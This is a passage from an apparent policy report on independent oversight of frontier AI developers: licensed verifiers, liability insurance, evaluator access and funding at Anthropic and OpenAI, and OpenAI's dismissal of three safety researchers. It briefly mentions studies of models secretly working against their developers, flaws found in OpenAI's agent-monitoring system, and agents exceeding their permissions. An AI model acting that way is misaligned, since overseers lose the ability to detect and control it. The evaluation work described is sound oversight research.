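In several American schemes, governments license private "independent verification organisations", which then check AI developers. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five of them. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepts a false safety claim may have to pay for the resulting damage, so it has a financial reason to check.

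An insurer may also care about harms that a single company would ignore. Research by the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gets no reward for protecting them, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that AI companies insure each other through a jointly owned insurer that enforces standards and reviews incidents. Each company would then lose money when another was careless. But because the companies would own the insurer, they might agree to keep its standards low.

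So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a fault in a popular model that hit thousands of customers at once. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, at least twice his figure. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things.

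Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that insurers can price events that have not happened. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants them to do the same for the most severe AI risks. That would at least show how much insurers disagree. But an insurer still needs someone to inspect the developer before it can set a sensible premium. Compulsory insurance would therefore change who hires the auditor, which may be its main benefit, but it would not make the models easier to test.

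### Who chooses, pays and limits the evaluators?

For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had named METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and Faculty (an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, where SecureBio started, evaluators study narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts and they may object publicly. The third adds access much like an employee's.

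METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers and office space. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their tasks differ:

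- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
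- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms show how a company can restrict an evaluator without having a veto. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This right is valuable because readers can then see that something is missing, as they could from a gap in a numbered list of test flights.

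thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is a serious omission, since claims about what a company did are the easiest kind to audit.

Companies can show regulators the evidence while still protecting trade secrets. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received their 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. A law could require companies to give a regulator the full report in confidence and let the evaluator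 test the fixes.

AI developers pay some of their outside reviewers but not others. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work, although it said in a blog post that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. There are few frontier developers, and even an AI auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17 per cent from each, which is above both thresholds.

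Brundage's institute has received money from the AI Underwriting Company and from current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Underwriting Company, where Dattani worked in January 2026, could gain if insurers demanded audits. These interests don't make the institute's arguments wrong, but a regulator should know about them.

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessments. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo had about 15 to 20 in January, so six people at OpenAI would equal roughly a third of its staff. Funding is arriving quickly, but training people who can examine a frontier developer will take longer. METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months,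 compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. The Wall Street Journal interviewed both sides for its report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

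OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal design to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of that incident. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, which the company had not approved for this use. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, and that its investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a company statement that the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

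The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never got a written explanation. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to him. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three had warned colleagues about new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to the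 press.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The firings may affect other staff the same way whoever is right. The three researchers told the company's safety committees that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably tell an evaluator less.

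A company does need to stop leaks, and clear written rules would help both the company and its staff. The three researchers, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A legislature could also prohibit retaliation against employees who answer an evaluator's questions, as SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger to the attorney general.

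### Where the comparison with certified products breaks down

Regulators of aircraft and electrical goods use methods such as signatures, files, deadlines and penalties. These methods transfer quite well to claims about what an AI developer did, but less well to claims about what a model can't or won't do.

Frontier AI has no settled requirements for a certifier to check. A drone must broadcast its position to within 100 feet, but nobody has agreed how often an AI agent may exceed its permissions, or how to count the violations. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit. Until such criteria exist, a certificate for a frontier model would mostly reflect one auditor's judgment of what is good enough.

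The product also changes too fast for this kind of testing. A regulator could ask for 300,000 clean runs of the bill-paying agent in real use, which would take 150 days if people checked 2,000 a day. Ball said in February that new models were coming out every three to four months, so the developer would probably replace the agent before the checkers finished, and the count would have to start again. A drone maker can also change its design, but it seldom alters every drone already in use overnight.

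AI regulators have few past failures to learn from. The FAA could count how many fatal accidents in light-sport aircraft involved design or manufacture. Frontier AI has produced break-ins and near misses but no known catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 covers, so nobody can check which test results would have predicted one. Reports of near misses are the best substitute, which makes the gaps in SB 53's reporting rules more serious.

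Finally, the harm could exceed what any company can pay. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at close to $2 trillion. A company worth that much could pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $20 trillion disaster, so by Shavell's reasoning, fines and lawsuits would give it too little reason to be careful.

A regulator that discovers a mistake can sometimes limit the damage. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the authorities can order the company to switch it off, much as they can withdraw a drone's permit. They can't recall an open model like gpt-oss-120b from everyone who has downloaded it. For open models, a regulator has to see reviewed evidence or an independent result before release, because later checks can't undo the effects of a false claim.
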